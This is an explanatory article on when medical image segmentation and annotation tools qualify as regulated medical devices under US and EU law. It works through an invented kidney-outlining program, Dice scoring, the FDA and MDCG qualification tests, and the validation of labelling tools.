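# When medical image segmentation and annotation software becomes a regulated medical device

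## What segmentation software does and the terms device law uses

Medical image segmentation means marking structures such as organs, blood vessels and tumours on a scan. Doctors use the result to measure a tumour, plan an operation or aim radiotherapy, and engineers use it to train and test models that do the marking automatically. Whether software for this work is legally a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends people to do with it, so two programs that do the same thing to the same image can have different legal status. If a program is a device, as a pacemaker or an X-ray machine is, someone is legally responsible for it and often has to satisfy an outside reviewer before selling it.

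### From a scan to a mask

A computed tomography (CT) scanner uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of the body. The picture is a grid of voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels, and each voxel holds a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. An abdominal scan commonly has a few hundred slices of 512 by 512 voxels, which makes tens of millions in total. Segmenting the scan means dividing those voxels into regions that match the structures of interest, which is roughly the definition in *MeshMetrics* (2025), a paper on software for scoring segmentations.

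The result for one structure, such as a kidney, is a mask, which is a second grid of the same size with a 1 in every voxel that belongs to the structure and a 0 everywhere else. A contour is the outline of that mask on a slice. Masks make structures easy to measure. If each voxel is 0.8 by 0.8 by 3 mm, a structure of 52,000 voxels has a volume of about 100 ml.

The oldest way to make a mask is to draw it by hand. *The KiTS19 Challenge Data* (Heller, Sathianathen and colleagues, 2019) describes how medical students outlined kidneys and tumours on the scans of 300 patients who had undergone surgery for a kidney tumour. On roughly 50 slices per patient, the students drew one line round the whole kidney, including any tumour or cyst, and a second line to separate tumour from kidney. Software filled in the slices between and removed fat, which is much less dense on CT than kidney tissue, and another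 student checked every case. At the hilum, the hollow where vessels and the ureter meet the kidney, the team could not reliably tell those structures from kidney tissue, so by convention they labelled the whole hollow "kidney". Models trained on these masks are therefore trained on that convention.

Drawing by hand is slow, so many tools now start from a model's proposal that a person corrects. *nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model. The user clicks on a tumour, scribbles across it or draws a loose lasso round it on a single slice, and the model returns a full 3D mask. The user then marks what is missing or wrongly included, and the model computes a new mask. On 12 tumours from radiotherapy planning scans, this took about 179 seconds per case, against 635 seconds by hand. Besides fixing mistakes, the corrections also specify what the user wants to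 segment, since a click inside a liver tumour could mean the tumour, the liver without it, or both together.

Fully automated software removes the need to draw outlines by hand. In *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) presented HoloCT, a model that takes a scan and a written request and returns masks. They developed and tested it on 195,921 CT scans. HoloCT also answers questions about a scan, writes radiology reports and looks for disease. In a retrospective test on thyroid tumours and colon lesions, it was more accurate than all four participating radiologists. One model can now both outline an organ and offer a diagnosis, functions that device regulators may treat quite differently.

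### Dice and Hausdorff

To judge a mask, people compare it with a reference standard, usually a segmentation by experts. The most common score is the Dice coefficient. If A is the set of voxels in the reference and B the set in the model's mask, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the size of A and A∩B is the part the two have in common. A score of 1 means identical masks and 0 means no overlap. Suppose the reference for a kidney is 100 ml, the model's mask is 90 ml and they share 85 ml. Dice is then 2 × 85 / (100 + 90) = 170/190, or 0.895. The model has missed 15 ml of kidney and marked 5 ml of something else as kidney.

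The score does not show where the missing 15 ml lies. It could be a thin rim around the whole organ, which may not matter much, or a single lump at one end, which may. The Hausdorff distance helps distinguish the two. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other, so a single lump raises it sharply. Researchers often use the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, so that a few odd voxels do not determine the result. *MeshMetrics* lists both measures among the most widely used, but warns that distances are harder than overlaps to compute correctly on a grid.

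Size also distorts Dice, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists small structures among the coefficient's weak points. If a model's outline runs 1 mm inside the true edge of a spherical tumour all the way round, Dice is 0.95 for a tumour 6 cm across but 0.84 for one 2 cm across. It is therefore a bad idea to use a single threshold for a "good" score across organs and tumours of every size.

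The reference segmentation can also be wrong. Heller, Isensee and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The KiTS21 Challenge*, a report on a later competition with the kidney scans, that no segmentation dataset is or ever will be exactly correct. Radiologists cannot always see where a tumour ends, and people who outline hundreds of structures get tired and make mistakes. To control for these mistakes, the organisers had a medical trainee put a box round each structure and place a few pins along its intended edge, and then had laypeople draw the outline three separate times.

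Heller and colleagues measured the consistency of the original dataset's annotations by repeating the whole annotation process on 30 cases. The two rounds agreed with a Dice score of 0.983 for kidney and tumour together, but only 0.923 for the tumour alone. The tumour score is a practical ceiling, because a model that scores 0.92 on these tumours matches the reference about as closely as the two rounds of annotation matched each other. The winner of the 2019 competition reached 0.974 for kidney and 0.851 for tumour, according to *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (2019).

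Models have become far more general since then. Xie and colleagues report a mean Dice of 0.816 for HoloCT across 272 kinds of structure and lesion, slightly above the 0.799 of 82 separate networks, each trained for a single dataset. Those test scans came from the same collections as the training scans. On new collections, HoloCT's mean fell to 0.658 for 37 familiar kinds of target and to 0.414 for 14 unfamiliar ones. The targets differ between the tests, and averages over such a mixture are a poor guide to performance on kidneys in particular, but a hospital should not expect a published Dice score to hold for its own scanners and patients.

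In the test on 12 tumours, Isensee and colleagues found a median Dice score of 0.842 between a resident and a specialist, and 0.794 between the specialist and the model-assisted masks. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the tool performs at expert level. That may well be true, but 12 cases are too few to rule out a real gap, and the time saving is the more convincing result.

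None of these scores measures what happens to a patient. *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (Royal College of Radiologists, UK, 2024) describes such geometric tests as easy to perform but of very limited clinical relevance, and recommends that departments also compare the radiation doses that result from different contours.

### One program, four uses

The kidney program, an invented example, is free, open-source software with drawing tools and a built-in model that outlines kidneys and kidney tumours on CT. Its developers put the code and the model on a public website, and four groups download the same version.

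A university laboratory uses the software to label a training set. Staff open old scans, use the model to generate draft masks, correct them and save the corrected masks as examples for a new model. Nobody looks at the scans to treat the patients.

A second group runs a retrospective study. It measures tumours on the scans of patients who had surgery years ago and checks whether tumour size or shape correlates with their outcomes. Urologists already score kidney tumours by features such as location and diameter. Heller and colleagues released their dataset partly so that others could use masks to develop finer measures, such as the area of contact between tumour and kidney. The study's results may eventually change care, but the patients in it have already had their operations.

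A surgeon opens the program the week before a partial nephrectomy, an operation that removes a kidney tumour and spares the rest of the organ. Surgeons prefer this operation where it is feasible because the patient keeps more kidney function. The surgeon rotates the 3D mask and decides where to cut. If the tumour mask is too small on one side, the plan may leave cancer behind.

The fourth group works in radiotherapy. Staff outline the target, which should receive a high dose, and the nearby healthy organs ("organs at risk"), which should receive as little as possible. NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for England's National Health Service (NHS), says that auto-contouring products produce a first set of outlines, which trained staff then review and change as needed. The kidneys are organs at risk when the target is elsewhere in the abdomen, so the kidney program could supply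 their outlines. An error in these outlines can expose healthy kidney to radiation or lead staff to give a tumour less dose than they safely could.

The code is identical in all four places, but its legal status can differ. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that tools for pure research need no CE mark, the sign of conformity with European device rules, while auto-contouring systems for treatment are medical devices under strict regulation. A team can therefore turn a research tool into a medical device without changing the software, by offering it for a different purpose.

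### The legal terms

*Intended purpose* comes first because the other decisions depend on it. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (the MDR), it means the use the manufacturer gives for the device on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical data. A sentence on the kidney program's download page about planning operations could therefore count toward its intended purpose. US law has a similar term, "intended use", and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, may also consider other evidence.

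Much depends on what the manufacturer claims the software does. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) includes the example of a program that finds organs on CT and that, according to its manufacturer, detects aortic aneurysms, spinal fractures and liver cysts. The group, a committee of member-state representatives whose guidance is not binding, adds that changing the intended purpose of the same device might call for a different approach to the evidence.

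*Qualification* is the decision whether a product is a medical device at all. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion for qualification.

*Classification* assigns a product that is a device to a *risk class* and takes potential harm into account. The class determines how strictly someone other than the maker checks the device. The EU has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest) and the United States has three (I, II and III). Classes with the same numeral are not equivalent, so a reference to "class II" is unclear without the country.

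The *manufacturer* is the person or organisation that the law holds responsible for a device. Under the MDR, this is whoever makes the device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A company that sold the kidney program for surgical planning under its own brand could therefore become the manufacturer even if it had written none of the code.

*510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is the FDA's permission to sell a device after the applicant has shown that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Clearance is for a stated use, which can be narrow. For example, the auto-contouring product Contour+ makes initial outlines of listed structures for clinicians to review, and its intended use excludes detecting lesions or tumours, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary,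 *Contour+ (MVision AI Segmentation)*. The kidney program outlines tumours as well as organs, so a company that wanted clearance for all of its functions could not copy that wording.

A manufacturer uses the *CE mark* to declare that a device meets the MDR and any other EU law that requires the mark. No government agency awards it. When the Royal College of Radiologists issued its guidance in November 2024, nine commercial auto-contouring products with the mark were available for NHS use, and the open-source alternatives did not have it.

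A *notified body* is an independent organisation officially designated to assess devices under the MDR. The European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal on the device rules that whether a manufacturer needs one depends on the device's risk class. If the law requires one, the manufacturer must involve it before applying the CE mark.

3D Slicer is a real application that closely resembles the kidney program. It is free and open-source, and is used to view, segment and measure medical images. Its developers distribute it for research and warn that it is "NOT approved for clinical use", though their licence does not forbid such use and makes users responsible for compliance. They also invite companies to build products on it. Polarean used it to build XENOVIEW VDP, software for evaluating lung ventilation. The 3D Slicer project lists XENOVIEW VDP as FDA-approved, but 3D Slicer itself is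 not.

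## Deciding whether a segmentation tool is a medical device

The developers of the kidney program first have to determine whether it qualifies as a medical device, because risk classes, clinical evidence requirements and outside review apply only to medical devices. In Europe, the developers have to make this assessment themselves, as the manufacturer. It almost always depends on the individual case, according to *Software*, a page from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea.

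The American and European tests both start from the software's purpose, and they give the same answers for the four uses of the kidney program. They differ more over what counts as proof of that purpose, which matters to anyone who publishes a free program labeled "research only" on a public website.

### The US definition

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, or a part or accessory of one, intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, unless they work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolised, as drugs do. The definition does not depend on price, so free software can be a device. Software for making segmentation masks that surgeons will use to plan operations can also be a device,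 whether a neural network or a person draws the masks.

A program offered only for labelling training data does not meet this definition because nobody uses its masks to diagnose or treat anyone, so no further analysis is needed. If a program is offered for planning kidney operations, it meets the definition, and its maker then has to check whether an exclusion applies.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded five categories of software function from the definition of a device, and two of them matter for imaging software. One, in section 520(o)(1)(D), covers functions that store, transfer, display or convert the format of device data, along with a health professional's findings about those data. It does not cover functions intended to interpret or analyse the data. The kidney program's slice viewer and file converter therefore qualify for the exclusion, but its model does not, because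 deciding which voxels are kidney means analysing the scan. An FDA regulation on image management and processing systems, 21 CFR 892.2050, strongly supports this conclusion because it lists image segmentation among the advanced functions of such devices.

Tools for drawing outlines by hand are harder to classify. If a radiologist circles a tumour and the program only saves and shows the circle, this looks much like displaying a professional's finding. If the program also fills in the outlines on slices between two hand-drawn ones, or calculates a volume, it is processing the image, and the exclusion is much harder to claim.

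### The exclusion for decision support

The other exclusion covers some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute, and a function has to meet all of them:

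1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

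Segmentation fails criterion 1. The FDA considers software to be processing or analysing an image if it enhances or manipulates the image, makes measurements, identifies normal or abnormal structures, or determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The kidney program does most of these things, and measuring a tumour's diameter would be enough by itself to fail the criterion.

Several of the FDA's examples resemble the kidney program. One function creates a radiotherapy plan from a patient's CT or magnetic resonance images, another builds 3D models from scans for planning orthopaedic or dental surgery, and a third reconstructs the inside of the airways from CT to help doctors place catheters and markers. The FDA treats all three as device functions. It says they also fail criterion 3, because a plan, or a model for planning treatment, is a specific treatment directive and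 not a recommendation. A developer could argue that a bare mask is not a directive, since an outline of a kidney does not specify where to cut, but this would not help because the function would still fail criterion 1.

The criterion sorts software by the type of data it takes in, which is a rough guide to risk. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient from the diagnosis and published studies can be excluded from device regulation if it properly shows the basis for its ranking, but a program that measures a harmless kidney cyst on CT for the patient's doctor cannot use that exclusion.

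Software that analyses medical images is a device only if it has a purpose listed in section 201(h), so failing the exclusion does not by itself make it one. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses images of the retina to control entry to a building, which is not a device. Similarly, a labelling tool works on real CT scans and would fail criterion 1, but it does not meet the definition of a device.

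### Why a clinician's review does not help

In the US test, a trained person's review of every mask is relevant only to criterion 4. A mask that is easy to check against the scan can still be the product of image analysis, so a segmentation tool is not exempt merely because a person reviews its suggestions.

The software in the FDA's radiotherapy example is a device even though a health professional reviews the plan it creates. The FDA also cleared Contour+ as a device, although clinicians review its outlines. Innolitics (2020) describes the same arrangement for Radformation's AutoContour, in which a model generates the first contours and the user reviews and edits them.

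In another FDA example, a radiologist reads a scan and writes down the findings, and software turns them into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation for a professional to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against that function if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings or make measurements, it remains a device under active oversight. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said this is because such software fails criterion 1. For the kidney program, this means that a radiologist who types "4 cm mass, left kidney" into a report-writing tool is supplying medical information, whereas a tool that measures the mass itself is analysing an image.

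Review has practical limits as a safeguard. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse when people are short of time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) adds that checking automatic contours is a different skill from drawing them, and that clinicians need training in it. It also makes the professional who approves a contour ultimately responsible for its clinical use, but this professional duty does not exempt the software's maker from device law.

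### The five EU steps

The EU has no equivalent of the decision-support exclusion. Software that combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment is a device there, even if only doctors use it. The June 2025 revision of the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance sets out five questions, which the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* condenses into a one-page flowchart.

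1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, software that drives or influences the use of a hardware device, or one of the products without a medical purpose that the MDR regulates anyway? If so, device law covers it by that route.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, compress without loss or carry out a simple search?
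4. Is the action for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it meet the definition of medical device software, which means software intended for one of the medical purposes in the regulations?

A "no" at step 3, 4 or 5 takes the software out of device law. The kidney program clearly passes step 1, and it passes step 3 because a mask is new information about the scan. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on lesser functions, changing how data look for cosmetic reasons, or so that another program can read them, does not readily make software a device. Sharpening an image or increasing the contrast of a finding does make it a device if the result is used for decision support.

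Under step 2, a tool with no medical purpose of its own can still fall under the MDR, which also covers accessories to medical devices. For example, if a company sold the kidney program's drawing tools specifically to make a particular radiotherapy planning system work as intended, the tools could be an accessory to that system.

The definition's list of medical purposes, considered at step 5, includes diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease, as well as the "investigation" of anatomy or of a physiological process. Read alone, that last item could cover every segmentation program, because tracing the border of a kidney is a way to investigate anatomy.

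In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (C-219/11), decided in November 2012, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records the electrical activity of the human brain, and said that it was not for medical use. Its competitor Brain Products argued that the system was a medical device and that BioSemi could not sell it without a CE mark. The German federal court asked the Court of Justice whether a medical purpose was required. The Court of Justice added that software used in a medical context is not a medical device unless its intended purpose is specifically medical.

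The ruling interpreted the directive that preceded the MDR, but it also fits the MDR well, because the MDR's definition now refers to "specific medical purposes". The ruling also carries weight in Britain, where the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 put the same directive into national law. It is the best authority available to the kidney program's developers. Their program can be used to investigate thousands of kidneys in a laboratory without being a device, even though a hospital could use the same output for medical purposes.

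### Whose benefit counts

Step 4 does most of the work for annotation and research tools. Software falls outside device law at this step if its maker intends it *only* to aggregate population data, to support epidemiological studies or registers, or to provide generic material such as treatment pathways that address no particular patient, scientific literature, medical atlases, models and templates. ("Models" in that list seems to mean reference models of the body, so someone publishing a trained neural network should not lean on the word.)

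In one of the guidance's worked examples, a program tracks a hospital laboratory's test volumes, turnaround times and pending tests so that managers can run the laboratory better. It passes step 3 because it calculates things from data, but fails step 4 because it does so for managers, not for the benefit of individual patients. Device law therefore does not cover it, even though its input comes from patients' tests and they presumably benefit from a better-run laboratory.

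The labelling laboratory's case is similar. The kidney program handles one person's scan at a time and makes a mask of that person's kidney, but the mask goes into a training set and the person gains nothing from it. In the retrospective study, each tumour measurement becomes a row in a table of sizes and outcomes, much as in an epidemiological study. Later patients may benefit from the new model or the study's findings, but this does not count in step 4, because if it did, the step would exclude almost nothing.

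The word "only" matters because a research use does not cancel out a function that benefits an individual patient. For example, the program's website might offer it for retrospective studies but also suggest that a urologist load the scan of tomorrow's patient to see how close the tumour lies to the renal artery.

The phrase about individual patients in step 4 comes from the guidance and does not appear in the MDR's definition of a device. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation. Step 4 is still fairly safe to rely on for a pure labelling tool, because such a tool would probably fail step 5 as well. *Brain Products* also supports this conclusion.

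### Auto-contouring and image viewers

There is little room to dispute that segmentation software for radiotherapy is a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group's examples of medical device software include an AI program that works with a CT scanner and separates cancer from healthy tissue by auto-contouring. The program is used during radiotherapy simulation, when staff scan the patient to prepare for treatment, and is intended to keep radiation away from surrounding tissue and prevent secondary cancers.

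The example belongs to a group of programs that have a medical purpose and also drive or influence hardware. The kidney program controls no scanner, but it can still qualify as a medical device because software with its own medical purpose can qualify independently of any hardware. Leaving out the AI would not exempt it either, since the revised guidance applies the same criteria to AI-enabled software as to other software, according to a post on LexBlog.

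Image viewers are harder to classify. The closest example in the guidance is the image management system used in digital pathology, where laboratories scan slides of tissue and doctors examine them on a screen. The guidance describes such a system as software to access, display, annotate, manage, store, archive and share images. A system used only for viewing, archiving and transmitting images is not a device under the guidance, but this exemption does not mention annotation.

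That gap probably matters less than it seems. A pathologist who types "check margin here" and pins the note to a slide is using the system only to store and retrieve information, which seems unlikely to concern a regulator. At the other end, the guidance treats a system as a device if it supports diagnosis with functions that alter image data or with complex quantitative functions. Drawing a line round a tumour falls between the two. If the software only stores the line, it is reasonable to treat the line like the note. If it calculates the tumour's area from the line to help with a diagnosis, the maker should assume that the function is a device.

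Another example in the guidance supports that reading for CT. An add-on to an electronic health record counts as a device if it lets clinicians view and analyse scans with diagnostic tools, including measurement overlays. So a simple measuring tool may be enough to make a clinical viewer a device in the EU, as it is in the United States.

### Programs with several functions

The kidney program contains a file converter, a viewer, drawing tools and a model, and neither legal system requires a single decision on whether the whole package is a medical device. The FDA assesses software function by function and accepts that one product can have both device and non-device functions.

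The leading EU case is *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2017. Philips sold software for intensive care and anaesthesia that used a patient's data to warn doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and Snitem, the French medical technology trade association, argued that software already carrying a CE mark as a medical device should not also need the French certificate.

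The Court ruled that the function using patient-specific data in this way is a medical device, even though the software does not act in or on the body. It contrasted this with software that only stores and transmits patient data. The Court also held that only the modules that meet the definition need the CE mark when a program's other modules neither meet it nor serve as accessories.

Under *Snitem*, a developer cannot argue that a segmentation mask falls outside device law because it is harmless information on a screen. The software in that case also only displayed information, and it was still a medical device. But the developer can keep the viewer and the converter outside device law even if a clinical planning module in the same product is regulated.

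Under the guidance, a manufacturer that splits a program into regulated and unregulated modules must mark the boundaries between them, tell users which modules carry the CE mark, and show that the combination is safe. A statement on a website is not enough. If the planning module depends on an unregulated viewer for its display, the manufacturer must assess that display as part of the device, because a bug in the viewer could shift a mask by one slice and mislead the surgeon.

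### What counts as evidence of purpose

In the United States, 21 CFR 801.4 defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Labels, advertisements and spoken or written statements by these people or their representatives can show that intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

The EU definition of intended purpose is narrower because it covers only the manufacturer's own materials and statements. In *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the consultancy OpenRegulatory says the answers depend almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, not on how it works.

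A manufacturer cannot freely choose how to describe its software's intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group says the description must cover every function that serves a medical purpose, so a company cannot sell a surgical planning tool and mention only the viewer. Clinical evidence must support any medical claims. The MDR's ban on misleading claims also applies to advertising, according to *Software under the medical devices regulations*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

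Suppose the kidney program can export its contours as DICOM RTSTRUCT files, the format that AutoContour produces for treatment planning. The FDA could cite this design feature as evidence. It would be weak evidence alone, because radiotherapy researchers use the same files, but it would strengthen a case that already had other evidence. Under the EU definition, the export feature matters mainly because of what the manual says about it.

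The US regulation also differs in letting the FDA consider a firm's knowledge that people are using its product for a purpose the firm does not advertise. Under text added in 2021, the FDA will not infer a new intended use *solely* from a firm's knowledge that health professionals use its device that way. But this protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from 510(k) notification, so the developers of an uncleared research program cannot rely on it. Even so, a single email from a surgeon does not necessarily turn the program into a device.

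### "Research use only" and similar disclaimers

In US device law, the words "research use only" have a fixed legal effect only for laboratory tests. Under 21 CFR 809.10(c), a test product still in the research phase is exempt from the usual labelling if it carries the statement "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." and its maker does not represent it as an effective diagnostic. The rule covers products for examining samples such as blood and tissue, not CT software. The EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests also exempts research-only products, but the MDR has no matching category.

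The disclaimer on the kidney program is therefore one piece of evidence about its purpose, and it can be good evidence. If the manual describes dataset labelling, the tutorials use public research scans and the developers turn down requests for help with patients, the disclaimer is consistent with the other evidence and should hold. BioSemi's position was much like this, and *Brain Products* shows that the mere possibility of medical use does not defeat it.

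Even for laboratory tests, where the phrase "research use only" has official standing, the FDA does not rely on the label alone. In guidance from 2013, the agency said it would consider all the circumstances, including advertising that suggests diagnostic use, instructions for interpreting results clinically and help for laboratories in validating a product for patient testing. In an earlier draft, it had told manufacturers to stop selling to laboratories that they knew were using research products for diagnosis. It dropped this instruction from the final version, which suggests that a sale to a clinic does not by itself show that a product is intended for diagnosis.

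The same reasoning applies to segmentation tools, though some evidence of a medical purpose is stronger than other evidence. A demonstration video that plans a real patient's partial nephrectomy is among the strongest, because it is the developers' own promotional material and counts in both the United States and Europe. A surgeon's testimonial on the project's home page is nearly as strong, since the developers chose to publish it. The same praise on the surgeon's personal blog is not the developers' statement unless they link to it to promote the tool. A research paper that ends with the hope that the method may one day help surgeons is weaker still.

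Whether a sale to a clinic indicates a medical purpose depends on what the seller promises with it. University hospitals buy plenty of software for research, but a contract that promises a radiotherapy department contours for each new patient within ten minutes can't plausibly be for research. In the EU, the offer that led to that contract would count as sales material. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency takes the same approach. Under its guidance on borderline products, a general statement that a product is not a medical device is unacceptable if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

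The FDA has looked beyond a maker's description in judging whether a product is a medical device. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the feature was an unauthorised device. The agency has since relaxed its policy on wellness products of this kind, and a consumer wristband is very different from a CT program for specialists, but the reasoning may still be relevant to segmentation software. It would be hard to apply to a tool that outlines kidneys, which has obvious research uses, and easier to apply to one that prints "suspected malignancy" beside a named patient's tumour.

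### The four uses of the kidney program

Each row of the table applies to a program that its maker offers only for that use. If the maker offers the program for all four uses on its website, the clinical functions are devices despite the research uses. The classification depends on the maker's purpose, not the user's. If a surgeon plans an operation with a program that its maker really offers only for labelling, the maker's purpose stays the same, though the surgeon's hospital may take on duties of its own.

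| Use the maker offers | US test | EU test | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a training set | Analyses medical images, but not to diagnose or treat anyone, so it does not meet section 201(h) | Passes step 3; fails step 4 because the people scanned do not benefit | No |
| Measuring tumours in a retrospective study | Does not meet section 201(h) while the results stay in the study | Fails step 4, like software intended only for epidemiological studies | No, unless the maker also offers the measurements for patients' care |
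| Planning a partial nephrectomy | Meets section 201(h); goes beyond storage and display; fails criterion 1 of the decision-support exclusion | Passes steps 3, 4 and 5, since the mask helps to treat a particular patient | Yes |
| Outlining kidneys for radiotherapy | Meets section 201(h); fails criterion 1 even though staff review the contours | Passes steps 3, 4 and 5; closely resembles the guidance's auto-contouring example | Yes |

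## Labelling images to train or test another product

Suppose a company wants to sell software that plans partial nephrectomies, and trains and tests that software on masks made with the kidney program. The planner is a medical device, but the kidney program normally isn't one in this role, because its masks aren't used in the care of the people scanned. This is so even when the masks serve as the reference standard in the planner's final test.

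Bad labels can still harm patients. If annotators habitually draw tumour outlines too small, the planner learns to do the same, and a surgeon who trusts it may leave cancer behind. Device law requires the planner's manufacturer to control how it develops the product and what tools it uses. The kidney program's developers have no such duty. If the manufacturer shipped their model inside the planner, the model would become a component of a device, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for the finished product.

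### Validating the tool in a quality system

A quality management system is the set of procedures and records a company uses to control its work, from design to complaints. Device makers mostly follow ISO 13485, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), which reviewed the 2016 edition in 2025 and confirmed it as current. Clause 4.1.6 requires a company to have documented procedures for validating the software it uses in the system, which means showing that the software is fit for the job. Software must be "validated prior to initial use and, as appropriate, after changes", according to the clause as quoted in the trade magazine Quality Digest. The validation effort should be proportionate to the risk.

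In the United States, medical device manufacturers are legally required to follow ISO 13485. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a question-and-answer page, explains that the agency's quality rules have incorporated the standard since 2 February 2026. The current text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires manufacturers to document a system that complies with it. If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and the people responsible. The regulation incorporates only the 2016 edition, so a new edition would not bind US manufacturers until the FDA amended its rule. Inspectors may now read a company's audits of its suppliers, which they could not do under the old rules, and an ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from inspection. In the EU the standard is voluntary,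 but manufacturers usually follow it to meet the MDR's requirement for a quality system.

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) describes how to do the validation. This non-binding guidance was issued on 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from September 2025. It covers software, including AI tools, that a manufacturer uses in production or in its quality system, but not the device's own software. In the guidance, "intended use" means the job the manufacturer gives the tool, so validating the kidney program for labelling does not make it a device.

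None of the guidance's worked examples is an annotation tool, so whether clause 4.1.6 covers one is open to some argument. The case is strong for test labels, because the masks are part of the evidence that the planner works. It is less clear for training labels. The guidance excludes a debugger that a programmer uses while writing quality-system software and removes before release, and a company could argue that a labelling tool likewise leaves nothing in the product. But relying on that comparison would be unwise, because the labels shape everything the planner does, and ISO/TR 80002-2, a technical report on validating quality-system software, covers any software used in device design or testing, according to BSI's *Medical device software validation of software for medical device quality systems*.

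How much testing a function needs depends on what happens if it fails. The FDA uses the term "high process risk" when a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. In one of its examples, the risk from a program that orders factory materials is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it is high if the program also does the checking. In the kidney program, an annotator can see and fix a bad outline from the model, but perhaps nobody will look at the mask again after export. By the same logic, the export function should get at least as much testing as the model.

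### What regulators ask about labels

The most detailed list of questions comes from the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a top priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

The draft asks what expertise the annotators had, what training and instructions they received, and whether they could see each other's work. The FDA recommends that each annotator work independently. Otherwise the second person may simply go along with the first, and their agreement says little about how hard the task is. If clinicians set the reference standard, the company should report:

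- how many took part, and their qualifications
- what information they had about each case
- how far they differed from each other, or from themselves on a second attempt
- how the company settled disagreements
- what it did with cases that had no clear answer.

It should also have a plan for labels that turn out to be wrong.

The draft's list has no separate item for labels that a model proposed, but a company has to describe how it established the reference standard and could hardly do that without mentioning them. *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for studies of segmentation models, tells researchers to state whether people drew the contours by hand or edited an algorithm's rough version. It says that one set of masks per patient may be enough for training, but that a test should ideally compare the model with several experts' outlines, and that at least three independent experts are usually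 expected.

For one type of device, a binding rule already covers annotation. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, from June 2026, requires manufacturers to describe their training data, including "detailed annotation methods".

### How a model's first outline biases the reference

If a model's mask covers only 24 ml of a 30 ml tumour, all inside the true edge, and an annotator editing that mask restores half of the missing tissue, the edited reference is 27 ml. The model's Dice score is 2 × 24 / (24 + 30), or 0.889, against the true tumour and 2 × 24 / (24 + 27), or 0.941, against the edited reference. A perfect model, which finds all 30 ml, scores 1 against the true tumour and 0.947 against the edited reference. Using the edited reference therefore shrinks the gap in score between a perfect model and one that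 misses a fifth of the tumour from 0.111 to 0.006.

*False Confidence* (2026) measured an extreme version of this on neck images. The researchers scored one model's masks for 76 test images against expert labels, then scored the same masks against the output of a second model trained on the dataset's expert labels. Mean Dice was 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the second model's output.

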